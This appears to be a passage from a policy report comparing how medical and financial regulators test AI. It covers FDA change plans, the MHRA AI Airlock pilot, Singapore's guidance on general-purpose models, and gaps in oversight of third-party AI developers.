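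FDA scientists have worked on tools for testing AI. In one project, they set out to collect microscope slides of breast cancer, have several pathologists mark the immune cells in each, and qualify the result as a reference for checking software that does the same job. The pathologists often disagree, which slows the work and means the reference has to record a range of expert opinion. The agency also publishes a catalogue of research tools that it has not qualified, including a set of artificial mammograms for comparing programs that look for cancer. A manufacturer may use these tools but has to justify them itself.

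Even a qualified test would not establish how good a device must be. The FDA usually decides that by comparing the device with earlier ones. Most new devices reach the American market because their makers show that they are about as safe and effective as one already on sale. If an older program finds 90% of tumours, a new one that finds 80% will be hard to defend. But a general model that drafts answers to any medical question may have no earlier product to be compared with.

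In the past, a significant change to an AI medical device could require a new application to the FDA. The FDA can now approve a plan for changes together with the device. The plan states what the maker may change, how it will test each change and what result it must get. If the new version passes, the maker can release it without further approval. In effect, the maker writes the test and sets the pass mark, and the FDA makes them legally binding for that product.

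### The AI Airlock

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) opened its AI Airlock in 2024. It is a *sandbox*, a scheme in which companies try out products with a regulator's help before the rules for them are settled. The Airlock is meant to find out where existing medical device rules don't fit AI, and it does not approve products.

The MHRA chose five products for the pilot in December 2024:

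- Lenus Stratify predicts which people with chronic lung disease are likely to become seriously ill.
- Philips' software writes the concluding summary of a radiologist's report.
- SmartGuideline answers clinicians' questions from official British treatment guidelines.
- OncoFlow helps to draw up care plans for people with cancer.
- FAMOS watches other AI products in hospitals for signs that their performance is slipping.

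Three difficulties came up that a conventional device test handles poorly. The first was invented content. A fluent summary of a scan may mention something the radiologist never saw, and testers cannot simply compare the summary with a single right answer, because two radiologists may reasonably write different ones. The second was explanation. A doctor who sees that the software has rated a patient as high risk needs to know enough about the reason to decide whether to believe the rating. The third was change over time. Software that passed its test one year may do worse the next if the hospital buys a new scanner or starts to treat a different mix of patients.

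The pilot's findings feed into MHRA guidance and into the work of a national commission that the agency set up in September 2025 to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. The pilot itself did not change the law or create a pass mark. The MHRA began a second round that autumn with seven products, including software that takes notes during appointments.

A sandbox is a reasonable way to start when nobody knows what the test should be, but its results are hard to generalise. Five products are too few to estimate an error rate for medical AI, and the companies shared their problems with a regulator that was there to help them. A rule based on the Airlock would need a larger study, with cases the companies had not chosen.

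Britain's existing legal requirements are also weaker than one might expect from the Airlock. Makers of software in the lowest risk class can declare for themselves that they meet the rules. For higher classes, MHRA-approved private companies check the evidence. A good test for invented content from the Airlock would have little effect on low-risk products unless the MHRA required makers to use it or moved such software into a higher class.

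### Singapore's health guidance

In 2026 Singapore's health ministry and its medical products regulator, the Health Sciences Authority, issued guidance on AI in healthcare that goes further than the British and American schemes by covering evaluation of the general-purpose model itself. All eight health provisions in the mapping by Schwab and colleagues come from Singapore, and three of them concern this kind of evaluation. A hospital could therefore ask how the underlying model performs before anyone builds a product on it.

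The researchers coded all three as non-enforceable. The Health Sciences Authority can refuse to register a medical device, but a company that supplies only a general model has no device to register. The guidance can still work if hospital groups refuse to buy assistants whose suppliers have no test results for the underlying model.

### Comparing the two sectors

| Question | Finance in Britain | Medical devices in the US |
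|---|---|---|
| Who writes the test? | The firm for its own product, and AISI for attacks by general models | The maker, using recognised standards and qualified tools where they exist |
| Who pays? | The firm for product tests, and taxpayers for AISI | The maker, which also pays the FDA a fee |
| What does a fail cost? | Questions from supervisors and repair work, with restrictions or fines in serious cases | The maker cannot sell the device, or has to recall it |
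| What stays untested? | How the developer trained and updates the model, and how many firms' AI behaves together | General chatbots that people consult about their health |

Medical device makers pay for studies and FDA review because approval lets them sell throughout the United States. In the year to September 2026, the FDA's standard fee for the most common type of application was $26,067, and the studies behind an application can cost far more. A bank gets no comparable reward for testing an AI debt adviser. Testing helps it avoid trouble later, but that benefit is harder to account for in a budget.

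The consequences of failing a test affect how exact it has to be. An FDA refusal can put a small company out of business, so the company will contest a loosely worded method. A bank supervisor who is dissatisfied with a test can ask for more work and check again in three months. But most of these discussions are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the bank has met the standard.

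Medical regulation protects better against bad products, while financial regulation adapts faster to new dangers. A health regulator could adopt some of that speed. If AISI found that a model could break into hospital software, the regulator could ask the software's makers what they had done about it without revising its approval rules. For the riskiest uses of AI in finance, a regulator could follow medicine and require a bank to agree a test and a pass mark with it before an AI system is allowed to refuse loan applications, much as the FDA agrees a change plan.

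### Developers out of reach

Both sectors depend on companies that neither sector's regulator oversees directly. According to the latest survey by the Bank of England and FCA, 53% of the systems that matter most to British financial firms include third-party AI (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The FCA warned in October of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*).

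A supervisor can tell a bank to manage its suppliers, but a medium-sized bank has little influence over a large American developer. The bank may be unable to find out what the training data contained or when the model will change. Firms raised concerns about the transparency of outside models before live testing began, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes feedback statement on AI live testing service*. The bank can test the model's answers and stop using it, but if several large banks use the same model, stopping may be harder in practice than under the contract.

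The FCA has begun to address suppliers directly. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI*, published in November 2026, sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. A provider that does no regulated business has no supervisor and no upcoming review, so for that provider the document is closer to ordinary advice.

Britain's *critical third parties* regime is a stronger tool. The Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure would threaten the financial system, and regulators can then set rules for its services to financial firms, demand information and investigate. MPs on the Treasury Committee criticised ministers in April 2026 for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies into the regime by the end of the year, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In July, Bailey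 expected the Treasury to announce designations within days, but cautioned that some important suppliers might fall below the threshold.

Designation would help most with outages and attacks, because the regime concerns the resilience of a supplier's services. It would help less with a model that runs reliably but gives poor advice. It could also miss developers whose models reach banks through a cloud company, if the Treasury designated only the cloud company.

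Some risks appear only when many firms use similar AI. If the trading systems at twenty funds react to bad news in the same way, they may all sell at once, even if each passed its own test. No single firm can check for this. Breeden said in April that the Bank of England is testing for such "herding". A central bank is well placed to do so because it can collect information from all the firms.

Medical law has a different gap, because its coverage depends on what a company says its product is for. American law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. A general chatbot whose developer tells users not to rely on it for medical advice will usually fall outside that definition, even if many people ask it about chest pain. If a small company turns the same model into a heart-disease assistant, the FDA can demand a study from that company. The answers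 given to the assistant's few thousand patients would then have better evidence behind them than the answers given to the millions who ask the chatbot the same questions.
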